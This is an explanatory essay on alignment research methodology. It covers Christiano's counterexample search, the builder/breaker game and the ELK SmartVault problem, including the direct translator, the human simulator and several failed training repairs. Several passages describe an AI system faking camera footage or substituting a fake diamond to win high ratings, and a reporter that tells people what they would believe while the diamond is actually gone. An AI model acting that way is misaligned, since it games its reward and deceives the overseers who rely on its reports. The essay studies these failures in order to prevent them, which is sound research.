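# Judging alignment proposals by searching for counterexamples instead of counting assumptions

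## Two ways to judge an alignment proposal

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend, including systems too capable for people to check everything they do. An alignment proposal is a plan for training or using an AI system so that it does not act against those intentions. Most proposals centre on a training strategy, which specifies the data, a loss (a number that measures how far the system's output is from what the developers want) and a procedure that gradually adjusts the system to reduce the loss. Developers of modern AI train systems this way instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Researchers call the trained system a model, and whoever makes the proposal needs to argue that the model will be safe.

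Researchers can judge an alignment proposal by listing everything that must be true for it to work, and prefer the proposal with the shorter or more believable list. Or they can try to describe a concrete situation in which developers carry out the proposal faithfully and still get an unacceptable system. The best-known statement of this search for counterexamples in alignment research is Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021). That December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned the search into a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a case in which the strategy fails.

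### Why testing may not settle the matter

Building a system and watching it can answer some questions about a proposal. If the proposal needs models to do a certain task, Christiano notes that later models probably can do it if the models of 2021 can. Evidence of safety carries over less easily, because a training method may work only while the people supervising the model can still catch its mistakes and tricks. Christiano and colleagues fear that a strategy that works for AI at human level could fail soon afterwards, with no clear warning and too little time to find a replacement. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, makes a similar point in the discussion under his *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022): it is hard to learn what lies over the next hill by checking only this side. He admits to a bias against experiments here, and a critic in the same discussion thought that present-day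 experiments could narrow the uncertainty substantially.

Computer security engineers know another reason why a clean test record can mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an imagined conversation about software published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment theory. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, giving $2^{8000}$ possible inputs (roughly $10^{2400}$), and $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. Only about one input in $10^{2300}$ is bad, so a tester who tries a billion random inputs per second will not hit one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input may well find one.

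Yudkowsky's lesson is more about selection than malice. Any process that systematically favours odd outcomes will reach states that random testing never reaches, and an AI system that searches a huge number of plans for the highest-scoring ones is such a process.

Experiments are still necessary. Christiano expects practical work to outweigh theory by orders of magnitude even if the theory succeeds, and he thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming. But good behaviour in present systems doesn't show that later ones will behave well, so somebody also has to judge the argument for the proposal.

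### Counting assumptions

An assumption, in this context, is a statement that the argument for a proposal's safety needs to be true. Demski gives the most careful account of what an argument built on assumptions should look like. A good one has at least five properties:

1. It says clearly what it assumes.
2. Each assumption is as plausible as its author can make it, because any doubt about an assumption is a possible failure of the plan.
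3. The assumptions are few, because every additional one is another way to fail.
4. Each step of the reasoning is sound.
5. The conclusion guarantees something worth having.

The fifth property rules out arguments that need no assumptions only because their conclusions are empty, such as "the system will be safe unless it turns out to be dangerous".

People sometimes compare proposals by counting the unverified assumptions behind each one, but they also need to consider how likely each assumption is to be true. If an argument rests on ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the probability that all ten hold is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With two such assumptions, the probability is about 90%. An argument with a single assumption that is no more likely than a coin toss has only a 50% chance, the lowest of the three, even though it has the fewest assumptions. MIRI's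 dialogue contains the same warning, that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

The dialogue also illustrates what the method can achieve with an example about password storage. A programmer stores users' passwords in a file so that the computer can check them, and hides the file. The system's safety then depends on the assumption that no attacker can read the file. Encrypting the file only replaces this with the assumption that no attacker can find the key, which must be somewhere on the same computer. Hiding seven keys in seven places hardly helps, because an attacker who has obtained the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other six keys the same way.

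The better solution is to store no passwords. The computer keeps a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types. An attacker who reads the whole file still doesn't know what to type, so security no longer depends on the assumption that the file stays secret.

The list of assumptions may not be any shorter. The new argument depends on the hash being irreversible and on users not choosing easily guessed passwords. But the programmer has replaced an assumption that attackers will constantly try to break with others that are easier to defend, and simply counting assumptions could miss that improvement.

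There is a strong case for working this way. Demski edited the *Security Mindset* entry on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, which includes an earlier, shorter version of his list. The entry points out that a designer can go on finding and patching new flaws forever. A positive argument from a few solid assumptions gives a reason to believe that no flaws remain, which a long record of repairs does not.

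### Searching for counterexamples

Christiano describes his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm for alignment and thinking of a plausible story about how that algorithm fails. Such a story, called a counterexample, describes a concrete and plausible way that developers could follow the training strategy and still get an unacceptable result. He is mainly concerned with results in which an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects an algorithm if it cannot compete with ordinary training.

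His simplest example concerns human feedback. An AI system observes the world through cameras and chooses physical actions. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video will get a high rating.

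The failure story goes as follows. The predictive model captures more about the world than the human raters understand. Among the available plans are some that gather influence by means no rater could recognise in a video, and then use that influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than any future that the system could really bring about. The search therefore settles on a plan that produces the fake. (ARC's report gives the same difficulty a more vivid setting, a vault that guards a diamond.)

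Christiano thinks this is fairly likely in the end but far from certain. He claims only that nothing he knows about the world contradicts the story, which is enough for him to drop the algorithm and look for one that could handle the case.

His next step depends on how the search is going. If he has no failure story that covers a whole family of algorithms, he tries to write one. If he cannot, he specifies an algorithm in more detail, because failures are easier to find in a detailed algorithm. When every algorithm he has looks doomed, he uses the failure stories to work out what the next one must handle. If he cannot think of a new algorithm, he fills in the details of the stories and looks for contradictions. Sometimes this leads him to adopt an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it.

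Christiano's method also introduces assumptions, but late and one at a time, each with a case that shows what could go wrong without that assumption. A list written at the start lacks such cases, and it can contain only the assumptions its author thought of.

### How a counterexample bears on a list

A safety argument has the form of a conditional. If the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ all hold, then the system is safe ($S$):

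$$(A_1 \land A_2 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow S$$

If developers carry out the proposal and the system is unsafe, either at least one of the assumptions is false or all of them are true and the conditional is wrong. Demski therefore gives the breaker two jobs. One is to expose an implausible assumption by describing a plausible case in which it fails. The other is to find a hole, a counterexample in which every stated assumption holds but the proposal still fails.

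Both occur in everyday life. Some companies that did not want replies to their automatic email used the return address donotreply@donotreply.com, wrongly assuming that anything sent there would go nowhere. According to a blog post quoted in MIRI's dialogue, somebody registered the domain donotreply.com and began to receive the mail, including bounced messages with bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

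SmartWater shows how an argument can have a hole even when all its listed assumptions are true. It is a liquid with a unique identifier linked to one owner, and people paint it on their valuables so that they can prove ownership after a theft. The argument assumes that the identifier is unique, that the register links it to the right customer and that the police can read it. When the security writer Bruce Schneier, whom *Security Mindset* quotes, heard of the product, he suggested painting his own liquid on someone else's valuables and then calling the police. All three assumptions would still hold, but the liquid would identify Schneier as the owner of another person's property. He complained in Schneier on Security's *The Security Mindset* (2008) that designers are so busy making their systems work that they don't stop to notice how those systems might fail.

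An assumption count can't detect a hole in the reasoning, the fourth property on Demski's list, because it tallies only the second and third. The case for SmartWater rests on the same three plausible assumptions before and after Schneier's remark, even though the remark exposes such a hole. The builder can respond by arguing more carefully from those assumptions or by adding another, that only the owner ever applies the liquid. With that assumption added, Schneier's trick simply shows that an assumption is false. Whether a story reveals a hole or a false assumption thus depends on what the builder had written down beforehand, which is a good reason to demand that arguments state their assumptions.

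If an assumption is false, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, but the system may be safe anyway. A company could have used the donotreply address for years without harm. A long list of doubtful assumptions is therefore a reason to distrust the argument, but much weaker evidence that the proposal would fail. A counterexample is more informative because it describes how the failure would happen.

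Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Christiano aims for an algorithm for which he cannot tell any plausible failure story, but he does not expect a literal proof of safety. One reader of his post suggested that a stricter researcher would also want a written argument for the conclusion from concrete premises that are all very likely to be true. Christiano answered that he saw this as a further step in the same process. After trying for a long time to find a failure story, a researcher can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to write an argument that there cannot be one. On this view, the kind of argument Demski describes comes at the end of the search.

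### Where the method comes from

In its report, ARC applied the game to a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. ARC also set a worst-case standard, under which one plausible counterexample rules out a strategy, however unlikely the case. It then invited outsiders to play the builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC said it could describe a case in which each training strategy it had thought of so far would fail, and that such cases might or might not come up in practice. One contest participant, reviewing ARC's announcement of the report, wrote that most of its value had come from seeing the builder and breaker at work.

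Demski loosened the rules in September 2022. He treats the game as cooperative, since both players want a plan that works and each guards against a different error. The builder may argue for a conclusion that is only probable, as long as the assumptions behind the probabilities are explicit. Demski recommends playing the game on the whole alignment problem before choosing a part to work on. He also says the procedure is to some extent the ordinary method of philosophy, where one person makes a general claim, another finds a counterexample, and the first amends the claim.

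Theoretical computer scientists have worked like this for decades. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) surveyed results about what groups of cooperating processes cannot do, and described her method as a game of "playing the positive and negative directions of a proof against each other". She and her colleagues would try to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, then try to design an algorithm for it until they got stuck again. She reports that her intuitions about whether a task was possible were wrong about half the time.

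In one of her examples, $n$ processes take turns using a resource and coordinate through a single shared variable. Lynch's group wanted to know how many values the variable needs so that no process waits forever. They had a lower bound of $n/2$, which depended on a technical assumption, and tried to raise it to $n$. Fair sharing seemed very unlikely if the variable had too few values for each process to record its presence. But the reasons their proofs kept failing suggested what a working algorithm would have to look like, and they found one that needed only around $n/2$ values.

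In another case, a counterexample showed which assumption an impossibility result depended on. Lynch and two colleagues had proved that certain protocols cannot deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets. Their proof assumed a limit on the number of packets each message needs in the best case, which they thought was a technicality. Other researchers then devised an algorithm that succeeds without the limit, while Lynch's group was trying to prove that no such algorithm could exist.

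Christiano finds a closer parallel in the early years of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually replaced them with exact definitions. He concedes that the parallel is limited, because a theorist can specify a graph completely but nobody can do that for a story about the world. The theorist therefore has a firmer basis for judging what counts as a hard case.

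## Defining failure and constructing a first counterexample

A builder and a breaker can't start until they agree on what the proposal has to compete with, how many extra resources it may use and what counts as failure. Otherwise the builder could win by proposing that nobody use powerful AI, or the breaker could win by pointing out any minor flaw. Christiano and colleagues set these terms for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) using an imaginary high-security building called the SmartVault.

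### The SmartVault

The SmartVault guards a diamond with sensors, locks and traps. Together they are too complicated for the owner to operate, so the owner trains an AI system to run them. The system's central part is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's human-feedback example, the system then searches for the actions whose forecast video people are predicted to rate highest.

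The system can therefore fail in the same way, by choosing actions that replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The owner could install more cameras or send a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues approve of extra sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat them all. In the worst case it would incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. They also don't want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

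They would rather question the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with it, it must in some sense have modeled the tampering. An owner who could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without understanding how the theft would have worked.

The reporter answers such questions in ordinary language. A neural network computes in stages, so developers can attach the reporter as a second output to the stages in which the predictor infers what is happening. The original output still produces the video. Solving ELK means finding a way to train the reporter so that its answers match the predictor's knowledge.

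### The benchmark and the cost limit

The system without a reporter is the unaligned benchmark, the ordinary training method whose cost and performance a proposal has to match approximately. Formally, a benchmark consists of a network $M_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, a loss $\mathcal{L}$, and an algorithm that looks for the values $\theta^*$ that make the loss small. The builder has to supply a modified network $M^+$ with the same inputs and outputs, plus the ability to answer questions, and a way of training it. The result must meet four conditions:

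- Training it takes a similar amount of computation.
- It runs in a similar time to the benchmark.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is close to $\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta^*})$.
- When somebody asks it a question, it doesn't give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

Christiano and colleagues allow only a small amount of extra computation for the reporter, and ideally this amount would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark uses. For instance, if a benchmark that uses 100 units of computation needs 10 more for the reporter, one that uses 10,000 should need fewer than 1,000 more.

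They set a limit because they expect competition. Choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may be a very effective way to use AI. Somebody would then have a strong incentive to build such systems despite the danger, even if a safe version were available at many times the price.

Checking the limit may require experiments as well as theory. In *My research methodology*, Christiano imagines an argument showing that the aligned version is harder to train by only a bounded factor. Researchers would still have to measure that factor, because it would matter a great deal whether it is 1.01 or 101.

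A list of assumptions can easily leave out a proposal's cost. Even if nobody will pay for the proposal, its assumptions about how the AI system behaves may be very safe, and its author may never write down the assumption that developers will adopt it.

### What the breaker has to show

In ELK, the breaker wins by describing a case in which the reporter gives a bad answer despite knowing better. According to Christiano and colleagues, that means arguing for three claims:

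1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the words.
2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually the question concerns something concrete that people easily grasp, and the case is a central example of it.
3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

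The breaker has a good case if a thief steals the diamond and leaves a convincing fake. The diamond is clearly gone, and the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because its prediction accounts for the fake. A model that can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room" also understands the question. A thief who replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years would make a much less useful case, because people could argue about whether the original diamond had ever left.

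Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows" and offer a list of informal signs instead. For example, something in the model's computation should reliably track whether the diamond is there, and this tracking should lower the model's loss. A counterexample that shows every sign is strong evidence against a proposal, but the builder may still argue that the model didn't really know, and people then have to judge whether it did.

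They admit this is unsatisfying but think it does little harm for now, because the existing proposals fail in cases where hardly anyone would dispute what the model knew. That seems fair for a first counterexample. The rule will become harder to apply as proposals improve and the remaining failures become debatable. They would welcome reaching that stage as significant progress.

They also restrict the game to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that already have a clear meaning for the people who ask them. Suppose somebody secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, and a minute later the owner asks whether it is the same chair as before. A reporter that says nothing has happened is unambiguously wrong. If a ship's owners have replaced every plank, the reporter may answer either way when asked whether it is still the same ship, but it must not give a false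 account of why the ship still looks the same.

In another of their examples, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI system's predictions are based on viruses. The reporter doesn't have to teach them about viruses. A breaker also couldn't build a convincing counterexample on a question about miasma, because the idea is too vague for an answer to be clearly wrong.

The restriction makes the builder's task easier, and it could allow a system that is dangerous in ways people cannot describe. Christiano and colleagues still think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can settle the harder questions later. And in a world that is going well, people can tell whether others are alive and healthy without a subtle definition.

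### Why one bad case is enough

ARC uses a worst-case standard partly because it worries that a strategy may stop working without warning. Christiano also argues in *My research methodology* that a worst-case solution, if one exists, may be easier to find than one that only works in practice.

Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than working out how it would behave in reality, and a researcher can assess many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. The researcher can also spend much of that time on simple or extreme cases that are easy to reason about, since the algorithm has to work in those cases too. A researcher who has considered a very wide range of failures may also find an algorithm with a good chance of working on future AI, without knowing what that AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive.

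Searching for counterexamples mainly speeds up rejecting proposals. One story of how a proposal fails is enough to reject it, but before accepting a proposal, a researcher has to search for every plausible kind of failure, which could take years.

Christiano guesses there is a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to work, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story about how it leads to serious misalignment. He puts the chance that a worst-case solution is possible for ELK alone at perhaps 50%, though his co-authors hold different views. If the search fails, he expects it to produce some hard cases, which are simple situations where misalignment seems inevitable.

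### Is the task impossible?

Many people who heard Christiano describe the method thought he had set himself an impossible task, because they expected any algorithm to go badly wrong under some conditions. He answers them in *My research methodology* with what he calls a soup of optimistic intuitions.

One reason for optimism comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. An exception is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nobody has settled it, though researchers have learned a good deal about why it is so hard. Christiano thinks that alignment in practice is a messy engineering problem but that the worst-case version is more like a problem in theory. He has not yet seen a good reason why the worst-case version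 should be impossible to solve, though he would have put the probability of solving it much lower ten years earlier. He also notes that modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, so an alignment method might do the same.

His other main intuition is that a system that deceives its developers and resists correction is such a strange result that people who knew what they were doing should be able to avoid it. Readers disputed this in the comments. One objected that such behaviour is to be expected from optimising strongly for almost any goal, and that nobody could yet describe concretely how to prevent it.

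Christiano changed the wording and explained himself with a comparison. Opening a malicious compressed file should never cause a computer to record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. Badly written software might allow that, but careful programmers should be able to prevent it whatever is true about compression. By contrast, if someone asked him whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, he would first wonder why that would be possible. He thinks this is one of the few failures so clearly different from what the designer wants that one can hope to exclude them in every case.

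The comparison makes Christiano's intuition clear but gives little support for it. Programmers already know in some detail how to write software that opens files safely, and his critic complained that alignment researchers know nothing comparable. Christiano himself says it would be crazy to be confident based on such intuitions, and feasibility is one of his biggest worries about the method. A 25–50% guess is enough to justify the attempt, but not to plan on its success.

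### How strict the standard is

A reader of *My research methodology* tried to place it on a scale of five levels, according to what it takes to satisfy a researcher:

1. Naive alignment: there is a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: after a serious effort to think of failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment: after the same effort, the researcher can't think of any plausible failure.
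4. Ordinary paranoia: the researcher can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: in addition, there is a written argument from very likely premises.

The reader expected many AI companies to work at the naive level and the better ones, which have large and respected safety teams, to reach the typical case. Christiano's method seemed to belong at level 3.

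In his reply, Christiano didn't draw a firm line between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia, because plausibility is a matter of degree. As proposals improve, the most plausible failure anyone can think of should become less plausible, until it is obviously far-fetched. Christiano expects experiments to increasingly take over from theory as a researcher moves towards level 5.

Only level 5 requires listing assumptions. A researcher at level 3 can reject one proposal after another without listing any, but each rejection depends on a judgement of plausibility, which needs its own rules.

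### One round of the game

Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps, which they illustrate with the most obvious strategy for training the reporter.

The builder first proposes a training strategy. People can't reliably answer questions about plans they don't understand, but they can label easy cases. The developers therefore let a weak AI system operate the SmartVault, so that anyone who sees the video and the actions can tell what happened. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only clumsily. The developers train the reporter on questions about these cases and hope that it will keep answering honestly in harder ones. This seems reasonable at first, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer might be to put those inferences into words.

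**In step 2, the breaker proposes a test case.** A test case is a simplified world in which the counterexample takes place, and it needs only the details that affect the result. The breaker must specify how the predictor works internally and how the people who label the training data reach their answers. In this round, the predictor and the labelers both use a Bayes net.

A Bayes net is a diagram of things that may be true, with numbers attached. Each node stands for a variable, such as the voltage on a wire or the presence of a diamond, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. For every node, the net gives the probability of each value once the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, are known. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

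$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Inference means fixing the observed nodes and working out the probabilities of the rest. To predict the rest of a video, the predictor fixes the nodes for the first part and for the planned actions, then works out the others, including those for what the camera will show. Running the net forwards to produce a random example is easy, but reasoning back from an observation to its causes can be extremely hard, so a realistic system would only approximate inference.

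A small net with invented numbers shows how a person might reason. One node records what happened to the diamond: no theft (99%), an ordinary theft (0.9%), or a theft hidden by a false picture (0.1%). Another node records the final video, which shows a diamond unless there was an ordinary theft. Somebody who sees a diamond on the video concludes:

$$P(\text{diamond gone} \mid \text{diamond on video}) = \frac{0.001}{0.99 + 0.001} \approx 0.1\%$$

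The person is almost sure that the diamond is safe. The predictor has nodes for wires and locks that the person's net lacks, and from the planned actions it may infer that the picture is almost certainly false. It predicts the same video but infers that the diamond is not safe.

**Step 3: the builder describes the desired reporter.** This is the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has inferred into the terms of the human net. Suppose the predictor has a node for every position in space, recording what is there, while the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the position that contains the diamond and looks up which of those values fits. It can answer any question about the diamond's location, whatever the camera shows.

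Other concepts may be harder to translate. Christiano and colleagues admit they can't say in general what the right conversion is, or prove that one exists. The breaker doesn't need a general answer, because a counterexample can use a case where the right conversion is clear.

**Step 4: the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.** This reporter, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It then uses the human net to infer what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

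In every easy case a person would believe the truth, so the simulator and the translator give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ when the SmartVault's AI finds a plan that people can't see through. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

The simulator's answer meets all three conditions for a failure. The model can reproduce human reasoning about diamonds in detail, so it understands the question. The diamond is gone, so the answer is plainly wrong. The predictor got the video right only because it took the theft into account. A search for plans that relied on this reporter would again favour tampering with the camera whenever that fooled people.

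**Step 5. The builder may challenge the story.** The builder can ask for more detail, look for a contradiction, or argue that training would produce the desired reporter after all. Some stories fail this challenge. For example, a breaker might describe a reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues exclude such reporters because they expect the usual methods for discouraging needlessly odd solutions to deal with them.

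The human simulator isn't odd in that way, because the developers trained the reporter on human judgements, and reproducing those judgements is in a sense the correct solution to the task they set. Nobody in this round shows that training would produce the simulator, but the builder can't show that it would produce the translator either, which is enough for the breaker to win under the worst-case standard.

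After the breaker wins, the builder returns to step 1 with a new strategy, such as different training data or a penalty on simulators. If the builder's challenge had succeeded, the breaker would have gone back to step 2 to find another test case. In practice, the players often return to step 3 before giving up the strategy, so that the builder can revise the desired reporter using ideas from the bad one.

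### Is the test case too unrealistic to count?

The builder can object that no real neural network consists of one tidy Bayes net. A real network will use rules of thumb, learned shortcuts, different models for different situations, and probably methods nobody has thought of.

Christiano and colleagues agree, but reply that the test case is still legitimate because it is logically consistent and physically possible, and a Bayes net is a plausible way to reason about at least some of the world some of the time. If a predictor did work like this, the strategy would still have to succeed. This defence comes close to ordinary paranoia on the five-level scale, and it will satisfy only people who already accept that kind of standard.

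They also have an argument for other readers. A realistic predictor will probably use something similar to inference in a Bayes net among its other methods, so a solution will have to handle the difficulties of this case too. They tried several other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them. It would also be strange if a strategy worked for messy predictors but not for this one, where it is fairly clear what an honest reporter would do.

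Christiano had written in *My research methodology* that he knew of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. A larger, messier model is more likely to contain some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. He thinks a method is more likely to work for simple reasoning and fail for complex reasoning, in which case the search can start with simple cases and move on to complex ones. He does require the simple model to be capable, so a story fails if it depends on a model too weak to understand roughly what people want.

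Messiness could still affect when a failure appears. As a caricature, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works for tidy Bayes nets with fewer than $10^9$ parameters (adjustable numbers). The method might keep working for a messy system with up to $10^{12}$ parameters, because most of them don't belong to any single model of the world. The counterexample is therefore a poor way to predict when the method will fail, but it does show that developers can't tell from good answers to the easy questions which reporter they have trained.

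The same kind of test case can be made exact without being realistic. Christiano and colleagues do this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain changes in these totals in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor models the individual cells and assigns probabilities to the histories that fit the totals so far.

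Suppose somebody asks for the probability that the diagonal mover is at a certain place and time. The translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have the corresponding pattern of cells there. The simulator converts each history into block totals and calculates what a person who saw only those totals would conclude. Both reporters are short programs, and the difference between them doesn't depend on a vague idea of honesty.

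### What happens when the labels contain mistakes

So far the people who labelled the easy cases have made no errors, and the two reporters have scored equally well. Suppose instead that the developers collect 10,000 labels stating whether the diamond is still there, and that 1% of them are wrong. The errors are systematic, so anyone who saw the same video would make the same mistake, perhaps because of a misleading shadow. The predictor has correctly inferred in every case whether the diamond is there.

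The developers then run the system on 1,000 new cases. Fifty of them contain thefts that no person could detect from the video, and people would judge the other 950 correctly.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches with the 10,000 training labels | 100 | 0 |
| Thefts reported, out of 50 undetectable ones | 50 | 0 |
| Answers that match human judgement, out of 1,000 new cases | 950 | 1,000 |
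| Answers that are true, out of 1,000 new cases | 1,000 | 950 |

The translator has the higher training loss because it gives correct answers on cases that are labelled incorrectly. If people labelled the new cases, a final test on those cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the labellers would miss all 50 thefts and the simulator would get a perfect score.

Random mistakes would do less damage. If a tired person pressed the wrong button 100 times, neither reporter could predict which labels were affected, so they would tie again with about 100 mismatches each.

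Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside for most of their analysis. They see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors, such as these:

- Count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is better.
- Train a second AI system to point out how a person's judgement might be mistaken.
- Look for the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter, then check them again or throw them out.

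They also expect a strategy that reliably produced the translator from perfect labels to tolerate a few errors. If 10,000 labels were enough to train the translator, for example, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 labels has about a 37% chance of containing none. At one in 100,000, the chance is about 90%. A reporter that needed a billion labels would require an error rate of around one in a billion, which they think might be achievable with enough care.

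However, cleaner labels can't fix the builder's strategy of training on easy questions. Even with no errors, the translator has exactly the same loss as the simulator, and the builder still has no argument that training would produce the translator.

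## Eight repairs and how each one failed

The builder now needs a way to separate the direct translator from the human simulator. The developers could add training cases that the simulator gets wrong, or a penalty that is larger for the simulator than for the translator even when both give the same answers. Christiano and colleagues try three changes to the data and then five penalties, and describe a counterexample to each.

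### Changing the training data

The builder's first repair is to have a person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and bases a plan on number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets this case wrong, while the translator gets it right.

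The breaker answers with a better simulator, which uses the same human concepts as the observer but reasons far more thoroughly, as if it had checked all hundred vulnerabilities. The operator also planned the attack using human concepts, so the simulator can recognise it. The simulator gives a wrong answer only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and then the translator is wrong too. But if the SmartVault's AI finds an attack that no person could have planned, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that people don't understand, only the translator reports it.

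If people understand too little, AI systems could teach them more. Assistants could be trained for this with proposed methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. The assistants could suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". An operator who had learned from them could carry out and label attacks that nobody could have understood before. Even perfect reasoning with the old human concepts would give wrong answers in those cases.

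The counterexample to this repair is that science may need much more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent produced the predictor's knowledge by adjusting a network's parameters step by step to lower its loss, while science proceeds by steps that people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The builder is allowed only slightly more computation than the unaligned benchmark uses, so the computation could run out before people have learned everything the predictor knows. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed people that this amount of computation can produce.

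Christiano and colleagues say only that this looks plausible on the surface. A builder could refute it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but Christiano and colleagues don't see how to show this.

The third repair, imitative generalization, tries to give people the benefit of gradient descent directly. It searches through possible changes to the human picture of the world. For each change $z$, a trained model estimates how people who had adopted it, with AI help, would predict an outcome $y$ from a situation $x$. The search looks for the change with the highest score:

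$$\sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z) + \log P_H(z)$$

The first term rewards changes that lead people to predict well, and the second favours changes that people already find likely. People then adopt the winning change and use it to operate the SmartVault and label the results. If the search is as efficient as ordinary training, the labels will draw on knowledge that the assistants could not have taught people within the budget.

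The builder hopes that the winning change adds, say, an account of transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the model that predicts best may not represent diamonds. The word "diamond" might also remain but refer to something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed. Either way, people could use the model to predict videos very well but not to label anything except the videos.

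### Ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues call this problem an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. For example, people might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while an AI system thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example convenient, but consider such a deep difference about physics unlikely in practice. An AI system might also use broader concepts than people do, and make long-term forecasts from principles of sociology that don't involve what any individual wants or believes.

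They worry most about messy mismatches, where much of what goes on in the predictor doesn't resemble anything a person would call a concept. Large language models already looked partly like this in 2021, because researchers had recognised some of the structures inside them but not recognised many others. They also find it plausible that AI systems think mostly in familiar concepts that researchers just need to find. They don't think anyone knows enough to be confident either way.

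The search can continue after a mismatch. If aliens were simulating our universe, they could give us the code, a computer that can run it, and a program that turns the result into video. Scientists might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules on their own, but with the simulation running, they might need only a few years to work out which parts of it are people and chairs. The right answer might be obvious once they had it.

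Somebody would still have to explain how people could recognise the right correspondence for any model. If the developers simply train a reporter to find it, they may get a human simulator again. The builder still has no solution, but the problem is now narrower. Christiano and colleagues call it ontology identification. It covers the case where the predictor works by inference in a probabilistic model and the difficulty is matching that model with the human one. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK. Other hard cases include predictors that train further models of their own or search for plans.

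### Penalising the bad reporter

From here on the builder looks inside the reporter instead of only at its answers. The developers add a penalty $R$ to the loss, and a number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda R$$

With perfect labels, both reporters have the same $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$, so training should favour whichever has the lower $R$. The builder needs a penalty that is lower for the translator in every test case.

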